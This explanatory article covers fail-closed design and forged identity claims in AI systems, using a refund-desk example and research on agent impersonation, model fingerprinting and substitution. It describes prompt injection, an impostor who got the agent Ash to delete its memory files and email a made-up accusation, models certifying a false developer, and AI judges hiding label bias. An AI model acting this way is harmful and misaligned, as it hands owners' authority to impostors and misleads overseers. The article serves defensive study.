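# Fail-closed defaults and forged identity claims in AI decision systems

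## What is an identity claim, and what does it mean to fail closed?

An AI decision system is software in which an AI model makes or carries out a decision, such as approving a refund, routing a complaint or running a command. Such systems often give some requesters more freedom than others. A request from a manager, or from a model that the operator has tested well, may go through without further review. The system uses identity claims to determine who is asking. An identity claim is any statement in or around a request about who or what sent it. Most of these claims are plain text, which anyone can type. Spoofing means making a request carry a false identity claim. A system fails closed if it withholds the action when a check on the claim fails, is missing or cannot finish. It fails open if it allows the action in those cases.

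Suppose an online shop receives refund requests as records with fields for the order number, the amount, the reason, and the AI model that prepared the request. One model, reviewer-v3, did well in the shop's trials, so the shop lets it approve refunds of up to $5,000 alone. A member of staff must approve larger refunds, as well as requests from other models for more than $50. A request for $4,800 arrives with "reviewer-v3" in the model field. Someone who had learned the name typed it in, and the real reviewer-v3 never processed the request. The software looks up the limit for that name and pays the refund because $4,800 is under it.

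Every line of that software worked as its programmer intended. The fault lies in the design, which accepted a name as proof of identity.

### Claiming, authenticating and authorising

Three separate steps should come between the request and any payment. The sender claims an identity. The desk authenticates the claim by checking it against evidence that the sender could not produce just by writing it down. The desk then authorises or refuses the action, depending on whether the authenticated party is allowed to take it.

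The distinction between claiming an identity and proving it is old. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines identification as presenting an identifier to a system so that it can distinguish one entity from others. The model field does only that. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the usual practice on computers shared through terminals, where the user types the name of the person he claims to be and the system then requires a password. The paper compares protection to a guard at a door, who needs to know which people may enter and also needs a reliable way to identify each visitor, usually by matching something he knows with something the visitor has. The refund desk has a list of permissions (reviewer-v3, up to $5,000) but no way to verify who is making a request.

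Each step can fail while the others succeed. Suppose the real reviewer-v3 proves its identity and asks to refund $7,000. Authentication succeeds, but authorisation should still fail. Or suppose a stranger claims to be reviewer-v3 and asks for a $40 refund. The false claim makes no difference, because the shop refunds that amount whichever model asks. Forgery works only where the outcome depends on the name and nobody has checked it, as with the $4,800. Authentication also doesn't ensure good judgement, since the genuine reviewer-v3 can approve a refund that it should have turned down.

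A bare name can still be useful. Shirey describes the Identification Protocol, an internet service that returns a string of characters naming the owner of a network connection. He warns that the protocol provides no authentication and was not intended for access control; at best, it adds information for auditing. The shop could similarly use its model field to count the requests each model prepares or to trace a bug. It becomes a problem when a programmer sees the field in the logs and makes a spending limit depend on it.

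### Where a claim can sit

The same name can reach the refund desk by several routes, and they differ in who is able to write it.

| Where the claim sits | At the refund desk | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Request field | "reviewer-v3" in the model field | Whoever composes the request, and any program that handles it on the way |
| Message text | A line in the complaint saying that reviewer-v3 has already approved the refund | Anyone whose words reach the model, including the author of an attached document |
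| Display name | A chat account whose visible name is reviewer-v3 | Usually the owner of the account |
| Credential | A password, an access token or a signed message that comes with the request | Anyone can type the name, but only a holder of the secret can produce a credential that passes the check |

A field's label specifies what kind of text the software should expect, but not who supplied it, even though a labelled field looks more official than a sentence in a complaint. The desk can rely on the model field if the shop's own server removes whatever the sender put there, checks the sender, and fills in the field itself, and if nothing else can change it afterwards. The field's name and format stay the same, but its contents now come from the shop's server instead of the sender.

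Credentials are stronger because only some people can produce them. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that the operator of a shared computer controls neither the user nor the line to the user's terminal, so security has to rest on identification that is either secret or unforgeable. But a secret proves only that the sender has it. Systems can easily treat it as proof of more, as one company's products did in 2025.

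ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use for internal help desks and similar work. NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, an entry in the US government's public database of software flaws, describes a weakness in the ServiceNow AI Platform that could let someone who had not logged in impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. ServiceNow rated the flaw 9.3, in the "critical" band. In October 2025 it fixed the systems it hosts for customers, and the entry appeared in January 2026.

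AppOmni, the security company that found the flaw, traced it to the way outside chat programs connected to the platform. A connecting program presented a secret, which was the same for every customer, and gave the email address of the person it was acting for. The platform checked the secret, but this authenticated only the program. It accepted the person's identity from the email address without further proof, so an ordinary request field determined whose powers the request carried.

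AppOmni says the impersonation alone would have done little harm. The harm came from the AI agent it gave access to, which could create records anywhere in the system, and AppOmni's demonstration ended with a new administrator account. AppOmni sells security services, so its description of the flaw as the most severe AI-driven one yet found deserves some skepticism. But ServiceNow includes the central fact, that a stranger could act with another user's rights, in its own description of the flaw.

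### Failing closed and failing open

Suppose the shop now fixes its desk by requiring the real reviewer-v3 to send a credential with each request, which a separate identity service confirms. The credential may be wrong or missing, or the identity service may not answer. Few programmers would write code that pays out on a wrong credential, but the other two cases are easier to mishandle because the programmer has to anticipate them. If the code logs a time-out and carries on, the desk fails open, and an attacker who cannot forge a credential can instead flood the identity service until it stops answering. If the code stops at the time-out and pays nothing, the desk fails closed, and knocking out the service disrupts payments but gets the attacker no money.

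Errors of this kind are common enough that OWASP, a non-profit group known for its list of the main security risks in web applications, gave them a category in the list's 2025 edition. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* gives the category's name as "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions". Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* explains that when a financial transaction has several steps, failing closed means rolling back the whole transaction and starting again, because trying to rescue it midway can create mistakes that nobody can undo. At the refund desk, if the software has already marked the order as returned when the credential check fails, it must also remove that mark.

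This reasoning goes back to a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults and credited to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." By default nobody has access, and the rules set out the conditions for granting it. An allowlist is a list of what the system permits, and the system refuses everything else.

Saltzer and Schroeder's main argument concerns the mistakes that people will make when they write the rules. Suppose one version of the shop uses an allowlist, so a model may pay large refunds alone only if the desk has authenticated it as reviewer-v3. A second version uses a list of exclusions, so any model may pay large refunds alone unless its name is on a list of untrusted models, such as drafter-v1. If an employee misspells reviewer-v3 in the allowlist, the real reviewer-v3 is locked out, refunds pile up, and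 someone finds the typo by lunchtime. If the employee misspells drafter-v1 in the exclusion list, drafter-v1 starts paying out large refunds alone. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of error "a failure which may go unnoticed in normal use", and it could continue for months because the customers who receive the money are unlikely to complain.

Their second reason was that in a large system some things will get too little thought. If both shops install drafter-v2 and forget to update their lists, the first withholds the power to pay and the second grants it. The second shop would also grant it to a forger, who could use any name missing from the list and wouldn't need to learn a trusted one.

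Strictly, a default determines what happens when no rule mentions the requester, while failing closed or open describes what happens when the check itself breaks. The 1975 principle covers both, because Saltzer and Schroeder applied it to the inner workings of a protection mechanism as well as to its outward behaviour. A shop can easily get one right and the other wrong, for example by setting up a correct allowlist but writing an error handler that skips it whenever the database is slow.

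The argument about mistakes assumes that somebody will notice a wrongful refusal and report it. That was reasonable for people at terminals who could not open their own files. It is less reasonable for a program that retries a failed request all night without alerting anyone, or for a customer who reads a polite holding message and gives up. To benefit from the principle, a shop has to count its refusals and review the count. Saltzer and Schroeder thought their eight principles served best as warnings, not as absolute rules.

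A default also applies only to requests that are checked. Another of their principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, which they noted implies a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. They were wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If the shop withdraws reviewer-v3's spending power at noon, a desk that still relies on that morning's check will keep paying.

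### When the safe state is the open one

Engineers use "fail-safe" both for systems that fail closed and for systems that do the opposite. A bank vault should stay locked when it loses power, but a fire exit should unlock. According to NSI, a British inspectorate, electrically locked doors on escape routes that follow the standard BS 7273-4 should release when the fire alarm sounds, the power fails, or someone operates an override. In computer security terms, these doors are designed to fail open.

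Shirey's glossary lists both senses of "fail-safe" as "opposing design alternatives". In one, the term is a synonym for "fail-secure", meaning that the system stops in a way that keeps it secure, although this may damage something or hurt somebody. In the other, the system stops in a way that prevents damage to property and life, although this may let an intruder in. Shirey tells writers of internet standards to define the term whenever they use it. "Fail closed" and "fail open" avoid this ambiguity because they describe only what the system does, not whether that is safe.

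Whether it is safer to fail open or fail closed depends on which harm the designer fears more. At the refund desk, the main fear is paying a thief, and an honest customer who waits a day for $4,800 is only annoyed, so the desk should fail closed. A different action can call for the opposite default. If the same shop sold gas heaters and used a model to sort incoming complaints, a message reporting a smell of gas should reach the emergency team even when the system cannot tell who sent it.

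Sometimes a better design avoids the choice. Richard Smith, in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012), illustrates fail-safe defaults with a store's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. Canada's building code deals with a harder case, places where staff hold people behind locked doors. According to *Sentence 3.3.1.13.(10)*, a statement of intent from Canada's National Research Council (NRC), the rule is meant to ensure that security staff can still operate the door release in an emergency if the power fails, because people could otherwise be trapped. The rule therefore keeps a person able to decide whether to open the doors during a power failure.

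### Allow, deny or escalate

Software can do the same. An AI decision system can allow a requested action, deny it, or escalate it, which means suspending it until a person or a higher authority decides. Saltzer and Schroeder gave an early example of this with an airline. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings, and a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline might not let reservation agents print the list, so that a police request for the list goes to the right level of management. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a related device, the "prescript", as a rule that people must follow before they get access and that leaves room for human judgement about whether they need it.

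Escalation counts as failing closed only if the system doesn't grant the request while it awaits review. If the refund desk holds a doubtful request for two days and then pays it because nobody objected, it has failed open. The desk can fail closed and still pay the $40 refund to a requester without a credential, since the shop would pay it whichever model asked. It withholds only the extra power that the claimed name would have brought. That leaves denial or escalation for the $4,800 request. Denying such requests turns away customers, escalating them takes reviewers' time, and allowing them lets some fraud through.

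### The confused deputy

Even careful identity checks do not stop a requester who uses someone else's authority without pretending to be them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run, at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. Hardy explained that the compiler served two masters, carried some authority from each, and had no way to keep the two apart. Banning that one file name would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people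 had a legitimate reason to send output there.

A program in that position is a confused deputy, meaning that somebody tricks it into using its own authority on their behalf. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that AI agents will produce confused deputies in very large numbers. At the refund desk, for example, a customer writes a complaint that contains instructions for the model, a technique known as prompt injection. The real reviewer-v3 reads the complaint, follows the instructions and approves $4,900. The desk pays because the credential is valid and the amount is within reviewer-v3's limit.

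## Can a language model judge who is talking to it?

Language models are good at reading tone and context, but they lack a human clerk's ways of checking who is speaking. A refund clerk who is suspicious of a stranger claiming to be the manager can look at the stranger's face or ring the manager's extension. A model receives the operator's instructions, the customer's message and any attached documents as one stream of text, with tags to mark where each part came from.

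Models do not reliably follow the tags that mark where each piece of text came from. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activity which source it had assigned to each piece of text. Style influenced the assignment more than the tags did, and text that sounded like a user was mostly treated as a user's words even when it was tagged as tool output. A model may therefore misidentify the speaker even when the surrounding software has labelled the text correctly.

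### The owner's name in a new channel

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) encouraged twenty AI researchers to probe and try to break a group of AI agents in a live laboratory over two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging channels, stored memory and software tools. Each agent had an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. It could run commands on its own virtual machine and edit every file in its workspace, including its own operating instructions. Each agent's owner had set it up and kept administrative control over it. Everyone else was a non-owner, without that authority.

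In the eighth case study, an agent called Ash ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and had an owner called Chris. A non-owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash flagged the requests as suspicious, refused to deal with the person further and replied that such matters should go to Chris. The non-owner then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused because the account's user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, didn't match Chris's.

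The same person, still using the assumed name, then opened a new private channel with Ash. This time Ash accepted them as its owner and began preparing to shut the system down. It then followed the impostor's instructions to delete the files that held its memory, its tool settings and its records of the people it had dealt with. The impostor also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access.

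The claim was no better supported the second time. In the first channel, Ash could see from the earlier conversation that "Chris" had the same user ID as the person it had just turned away. In the new channel, it had neither the old messages nor the suspicions it had recorded there. Shapira and colleagues report that it inferred ownership mainly from the display name and the tone of the conversation, and made no further check. Its first refusal seems to have depended on recognising the stranger rather than knowing the owner, so it failed open and accepted the claim once it had nothing to compare the name with.

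Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID, as well as the display name, into the agent's standing instructions. Ash could then have checked the ID in every channel, however little it remembered. They call this a partial remedy. It works within Discord but is much harder to apply when an agent also takes requests by email or through other services that offer no stable identifier.

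In the study, Ash could edit its own instructions, and the impostor got it to rewrite the files where a user ID would have been stored. An ID kept there protects the agent only until somebody persuades the agent to change it. The model could also skip the comparison, since no program would enforce it.

Even a correct ID only identifies an account, which someone else may be using. In another of the case studies, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner Andy and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they relied on a message from the Discord account confirming that it was Andy's. A thief in control of the account would have sent the same message. The agents also dismissed every other proof the researcher offered, so a real owner who had lost his account would have had no way to regain access.

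The study shows that this failure can happen but does not measure how often. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one found the gap between channels. Cruder claims failed, with one agent refusing more than 14 variations on text disguised as administrator commands. But once the gap had been found, others could use it. After the two weeks ended, another researcher impersonated Chris in the same way and told Ash to spread a made-up accusation against a named person, which Ash emailed to its whole mailing list.

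### A test that the model sets and marks itself

*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) examined what happens when a user invites a model to question them about their identity. Abbas and Xu told five models that the user had helped to develop them, and asked whether the models could confirm this from the conversation alone. All five declined to accept the unsupported claim. Abbas and Xu then asked the models for ten questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user. They gave answers to the models that set a test, and asked those models to judge whether the user was a developer.

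| Model | When asked for an identity test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused, because it had no way to check the answers | Could not verify |
| ChatGPT | Set questions, but treated them as a test of knowledge | Could not verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Set and marked a developer test | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Set and marked a developer test | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Set and marked a developer test | Accepted the user as its developer |

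Nothing in the procedure tied the answers to a particular person. Mistral's questions covered an undisclosed dataset and private evaluation measures, but it had no record of the right answers. Qwen's response described the answers as too specific to come from public knowledge and welcomed the user back to the team. Abbas and Xu had assembled the answers from published information and general engineering explanations, without any staff record or credential. A model in this position writes the questions, sets the standard for a good answer and grades the replies. It has no outside record to check them against, so it can only reward answers that sound right.

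A computer checks a password against a stored record. Without such a record, asking harder questions would not solve the problem. Abbas and Xu point out that a convincing answer can come from public documents, a leak, a colleague or another language model. Even a demonstrably correct answer would show only that the user knew something, and ChatGPT accordingly marked the replies but still declined to verify the user. Abbas and Xu treat this as one case of a broader problem, in which models adjust their behaviour to claims of identity or permission that they cannot check against anything external. They credit Kulkarni and Tawade for this broader problem.

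The study is very small, covering five models and reporting one outcome for each, with no failure rates. Llama went through a longer script than the others, and Abbas and Xu identify ChatGPT and Claude only by product name, so readers can't tell which versions resisted the claim. The results show that a model can reject a claim and then reason its way into accepting it, but they don't support ranking the companies.

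### From a verdict to a permission

The false verdicts did not change any permission that Abbas and Xu tested. When they asked Qwen and Mistral whether verified status gave the user access to private systems, extra tools or looser safety rules, both models answered that it did not. This is fairly weak evidence, because the models were only describing what they would allow, and neither had a privileged tool to misuse. Llama provides a somewhat better test. After accepting the user as its developer, it claimed to see details of its own configuration, some of which did not match the machine it was running on. But it refused when the user asked for server names, access keys and other secrets.

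Abbas and Xu conclude that accepting a false identity and granting extra powers are separate failures. In Ash's case, accepting the impostor as Chris was enough to get its files deleted, because Ash already had the power to delete them and no other program had to approve the deletion. Qwen made much the same error in a chat window, where it had nothing to give an impostor. The software around each model determined how much harm the error caused.

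An integrator can accidentally build a system that treats a model's verdict as established fact. Abbas and Xu warn that this can happen when the verdict ends up in a summary or memory file that a later step reads. Suppose the refund desk uses one model to summarise complaints and another to decide them. A customer writes that a manager has already approved $4,800. The first model includes the claim in its summary and adds that nobody has verified it. The caveat is then lost when the summary is shortened to fit a length limit, so the second model reads only that a manager has approved $4,800.

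*Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) calls this "verification-status laundering". One agent passes a claim to the next, but the information needed to interpret it is lost or weakened. The paper says this can happen innocently, when software compresses a summary or a memory, or deliberately, when an earlier component presents an unverified claim as settled. However sceptical the second model in the refund example may be, the sentence it receives gives it no reason to doubt the claim.

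### What a model's name does to a judgement

The forger who typed "reviewer-v3" got past a table of spending limits, and there is evidence that a model's name can also affect another model's judgment. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write ten short blog posts. All three then judged the whole set with no labels, with true labels and with two arrangements of false labels. Claude chose its own posts as the best 46.7% of the time without labels and 60% of the time with true labels, but only 18.5% of the time when they were labeled as Gemini's. In general, the "Claude" label raised scores and the "Gemini" label lowered them. Votes for the best post changed by up to 50 percentage points, while ratings for qualities such as coherence changed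 by 12 at most.

Thirty posts on ten topics is a small sample, and these models are now more than a year old. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that real model names have reputations, so the experiment cannot separate a preference for one's own work from deference to a well-regarded name. They add that each model's writing style may have revealed its identity. The distinction between self-preference and deference matters little to a forger, who can exploit either one by using a false name.

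Chae and colleagues had ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so there was no writing style to recognise. The same models then scored the sets on a seven-point scale. A label described each set as the judge's own work or another model's, without naming the model. On average, the models scored sets labelled as their own 0.43 points higher than sets labelled as another model's, and all ten favoured the "own" label. Which model had actually chosen a set made no measurable difference to its score. In a follow-up with research proposals, scored out of ten, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

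Labels can also affect how models answer questions that, unlike stories and research proposals, have a correct answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with a single right answer and showed each model seven supposed peers who all gave the same wrong one. Without labels, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' 13.3% of the time. When the peers were labelled as members of the model's own family, the rate was 16.4%, an increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Labelling them as GPT models lowered the rate to 6.9%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

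A forger who gives a false family name replaces an outsider's label with an insider's, so the relevant comparison is between conformity rates of 6.9% and 16.4%. Soffer and colleagues did not test that difference directly, because they compared each label with the unlabelled condition. Calling the peers "safety-aligned", without evidence, had a clearer effect and raised conformity to 19.6%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering halved conformity in the unlabelled condition, to 6.7%, and reduced the effects of the family names to a level that chance could explain.

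Other experiments give mixed results on how much source labels matter. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found that three models judged faulty arguments similarly whether they were labelled as written by a human or an AI, and that the 505 human participants were more easily swayed. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found that models agreed closely on unlabelled statements but not on statements attributed to a particular kind of source, such as another model or a person of a particular nationality. The effect probably depends on the task and the label, which makes it hard for an operator to predict. A model's stated reasons may not reveal it either. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), AI judges favoured answers labelled as an expert's or a human's over those labelled as a model's, but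 did not mention the label when explaining their choices.

This evidence concerns answers and scores, but the forger at the refund desk wants an action. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) comes closer. In one of its tests, every model carried out a malicious request when another agent made it, and the models appeared to apply different rules to agents than to people. But that test varied the kind of requester and did not have the requester use a trusted model's name. There is therefore only indirect evidence that a model would pay out $4,800 because the request bore the name reviewer-v3.

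### Training for scepticism or taking the question away

The results give some support to training models to be more sceptical, since Claude and ChatGPT resisted a script that misled the other three. Scepticism also helps where no permission check applies. If a false label persuades a reviewing model to view a weak refund case more favourably, the desk will still pay any amount within that model's limit.

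However, training cannot give a model evidence that the request lacks. When a request contains only a name, the most accurate response a model can give is that it cannot verify the name, and the real manager gets the same response as the thief. A more suspicious model refuses both of them more often. Doug and Mira's treatment of the supposedly locked-out owner is an example.

There is a similar drawback when models deal with each other. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) places methods for making models resist their peers on a single trade-off between resistance and receptivity. Soffer and colleagues cite work in which step-by-step reasoning made models less likely to accept a consensus, whether it was wrong or right. They add that operators may send requests to smaller models that do not reason first to save money. In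 their tests, the labels had their full effect on models that answered without reasoning first.

Attackers can also keep trying. If a well-trained model accepts only one forged claim in a hundred, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes a hundred attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A one per cent error rate would therefore be poor for controlling access, though it would be excellent for summarising. In the Discord case, an attacker only had to open a new channel to try again, which also cleared any suspicion raised by earlier attempts.

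The alternative is to prevent the model's opinion about identity from affecting permissions. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) assumes that an attacker already controls everything the model writes, and examines whether the identity and authorisation software around it can still contain the damage. Abbas and Xu reach a compatible rule that nothing a user or a model writes should be able to create or change a record of who has been authenticated. Under that rule, even if Qwen welcomed a stranger back to the team, the stranger would gain no additional access.

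For permissions, this is the stronger case because it doesn't depend on how any particular model was trained and still holds when the model changes. An organisation that relies on a sceptical model has to retest that scepticism with each upgrade. Training is still useful as a second layer, especially for agents like Ash that already have broad powers. It should also discourage models from saying they have verified someone, since other software may accept the claim without checking it.

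A permission check cannot detect whether a label has biased a decision that the rules allow, so this bias needs a different remedy. Saraf and colleagues recommend blind evaluation, in which the judging model never sees who wrote what. The refund desk could do part of this by removing the model field before a request reaches the reviewing model. Chae and colleagues leave open whether hiding authorship reliably removes the bias. It would also be hard to withhold authorship completely at the refund desk, because a customer can still write in the complaint that reviewer-v3 has looked at the case and agrees.

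## How can a system check which model it is dealing with?

If a model's judgment about identity should not affect permissions, the software around it needs other evidence. Suppose the shop rents reviewer-v3 from a hosting company instead of running the model itself. The refund desk requests the model by putting "reviewer-v3" in the model field when it sends each complaint to the company, and the reply carries the same name. The name in the reply is the company's claim about which model it used. The company could have passed the complaint to a cheaper model and still filled in "reviewer-v3".

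In model substitution, a provider serves a different model from the one it advertises, either fraudulently or by accident. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, such as one with 8 billion parameters in place of one with 70 billion. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the difficulty of detecting this when customers can see only the text they send and receive.

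### What a model name refers to

Even an honest company has to decide what its label covers. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four levels of identity that the refund desk could easily confuse.

| Level | At the refund desk | What can change while the name stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds | The company retrains or compresses the weights |
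| Agent | Those weights together with the shop's instructions and payment tools | Somebody edits the instructions or adds a tool |
| Workload | The particular program now running on a particular server | The program restarts elsewhere, or many copies run at once |
| Delegated | The authority to pay refunds that the shop has granted | The shop narrows or withdraws the grant |

The shop tested one set of weights with one set of instructions, so changing either could make the results outdated.

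Catalogue names also complicate identification. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, studied models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. The same weights often appear there under several names, such as a dated version and a free one. Names ending in "-latest" come to refer to new weights over time.

Companies usually identify themselves to a model provider with an API key, a secret string tied to the paying account. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys. If a shop's refund and marketing agents use the same key, the provider can tell from the key that a request came from the shop, but not which agent sent it.

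### Asking the model

A model's description of itself is the weakest evidence of its identity. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) deliberately left questions such as "What is your model version?" out of their audit. A service's operator can write the answer into the model's instructions, and the researchers note that replies are inconsistent across gateways.

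*Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) describes a model called Ox Alpha that appeared on OpenRouter in August 2026 without its maker's name. Users tried about 300 times to get it to identify itself and never got a credible answer. After the maker came forward, the public version of the same model readily identified itself as GLM, from Z.ai. Xi concludes that the operator had suppressed the answer and could lift the suppression at will. Models can also misidentify themselves without anyone intending it, and locally run copies from the same family have called themselves Claude.

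If the shop relied on the model's self-report, it would have to trust everyone who can write the model's instructions or edit its replies, including the hosting company the shop is trying to check.

### Behavioural fingerprints

A system can check a model's behaviour, which is harder to fake than its name. Bruckner's method relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, a model gives some numbers far more often than others, and those numbers differ between models. Bruckner put ten questions of this kind, with one-word answers such as numbers, colours and animals, to 165 models in four languages, usually 30 times each, and used the distribution of each model's answers as its fingerprint.

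To check a supplier, an auditor takes a fingerprint from a source it trusts, such as the model maker's own service. It then asks the supplier the same questions and compares the answers using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The auditor averages this over the questions and accepts the supplier's claim if the average is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold rejects more impostors but also more honest suppliers. Bruckner found that, at the threshold where the two error rates were equal, both were 7.3% using all 40 combinations of question and language. With eight combinations, or about 120 questions, they were 10.6%. Collecting the full set of answers cost about 21 cents per model.

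A test with 7.3% error rates is useful for screening suppliers but poor grounds for accusing one. If 50 out of 1,000 suppliers were cheating, the test would catch about 46 of them and also flag about 69 honest ones. The real results could be worse, because Bruckner's impostors were the other models in the study, whereas a supplier trying to save money might choose a close relative of the advertised model.

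Honest suppliers also differ in their settings. One may run a model at a higher temperature, which makes its word choices more random, or add its own default instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) is based on the observation that such settings shift a whole batch of replies together, while a substitute model produces individual replies that remain unusual for the claimed model at any temperature. Its evaluation used 143,955 responses from 26 honest endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) and six substitute models. The method targets suppliers that send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, a practice that no single reply can reveal.

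A fingerprint describes a supplier's behaviour over many replies, so it can help the shop decide whether to keep using the hosting company, but it cannot establish which model wrote the reply that approves the $4,800 refund.

### What audits of commercial services have found

According to Bruckner, an earlier study by Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the maker's reference weights. Bruckner's own data include 34 cases in which two providers claimed to serve the same model, and in ten of them the answers diverged beyond the range for impostors. One company's flagship, sold under its own brand, was indistinguishable from an openly available Qwen model. Bruckner presents these as statistical deviations, and some may come from providers compressing the weights to save memory rather than swapping the model.

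In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap to test "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models in places where their makers do not offer it. They tested eight models on each of three services between September and December 2025. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised, and another three matched the right model but with unusually large deviations. One service charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned answers that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

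Zhang and colleagues also tested the tool on endpoints whose real models they knew. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. If those rates held for the commercial services, 24 endpoints should produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so error alone could hardly explain 11 mismatches. But the test used only six endpoints, with substitutions modelled on the ones the audit had found. In two of the 11 mismatches, the tool also identified a larger model than the customer had ordered (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini). A supplier trying to cut costs has no obvious reason to provide a larger model, so the tool may sometimes confuse models from the same family.

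The 45.83% is therefore not a fraud rate. It is also weak evidence about mainstream providers, because Zhang and colleagues chose three popular services from an unofficial market and excluded established channels such as Azure and OpenRouter. They also say that a fingerprint match supports a conclusion about the underlying model but doesn't prove it. Lin and colleagues studied a broader group of ten commercial gateways, each offering several companies' models, and also report silent substitutions, along with billing errors and lost conversation history.

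Zhang and colleagues found that the quality of a model's work does not always reveal a substitution. One service claimed to sell GPT-4o-mini, but its model matched Qwen2.5-7B, so they tested both models. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61% and Qwen scored 42.93%. The gap was clear only on competition mathematics, where they scored 14.44% and 3.33%. A substitute could therefore handle a shop's routine refund complaints well enough but fail on unusual ones.

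All three services passed the fingerprint test for Gemini-2.5-flash, but through them the model answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. If so, the resellers named the model correctly, but the official model's test results did not apply to the version customers received.

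### Counting tokens in a four-stage audit

A supplier that knows how auditors work can try to pass their tests. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that audits based only on output or style are often not robust against realistic substitution. Xi's August 2026 audit adds evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. Its main test was identifying Ox Alpha while the model's maker was still anonymous.

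Stage 0 uses archived web pages to recover the specifications the service listed for the model at launch, such as how much text it could accept and whether it could read images. These details can change later. Ox Alpha's listed limit was 1,048,576 tokens (the fragments into which a model divides text), while the finished product's was 1,310,720. An auditor who looked only at the later figure might have ruled out the right model.

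Stage 1 compares the launch details with the platform's catalogue. Of 422 models, 48 had the same input limit as Ox Alpha, and six of those also had the same output limit. This stage relies on the operator to declare the details truthfully, although an auditor can test some of them, for example by sending a very long text.

In Stage 2, the auditor examines the model's tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. Tokenizers differ between model families, and services report a token count with each reply. This count usually includes both the customer's text and hidden instructions that the service adds before it. If two services use the same tokenizer, the same customer text adds the same number of tokens to both counts. The difference between the counts then comes only from the hidden instructions, so it should stay constant whatever text the auditor sends.

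Ox Alpha reported 102 tokens for a short question and 198 for a long Chinese passage. The public GLM-5.3-Flash later reported 27 and 123 for the same texts, so the difference was 75 both times. Long passages are essential to this test because, on short questions alone, three unrelated models also showed constant or nearly constant differences from Ox Alpha. Those differences varied more over a wider set of texts, ranging from 69 to 77 for one of the models.

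Stage 3 covers behaviour, including error messages, handling of images, knowledge of recent events and the model's description of itself. Xi treats this as supporting evidence, partly because the test of Ox Alpha's knowledge had pointed to an older model.

On 23 August the evidence suggested that Ox Alpha belonged to the GLM-5.3 line from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Three days later Zhipu AI confirmed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash. This is one success in one blind test by a single researcher, Xi, who kept dated files but did not publish a prediction in advance. Xi also checked the launch details of ten anonymous models whose makers were already known, and none pointed to the wrong company. But this second check tested whether the declarations were honest, not whether Xi could identify a model from scratch.

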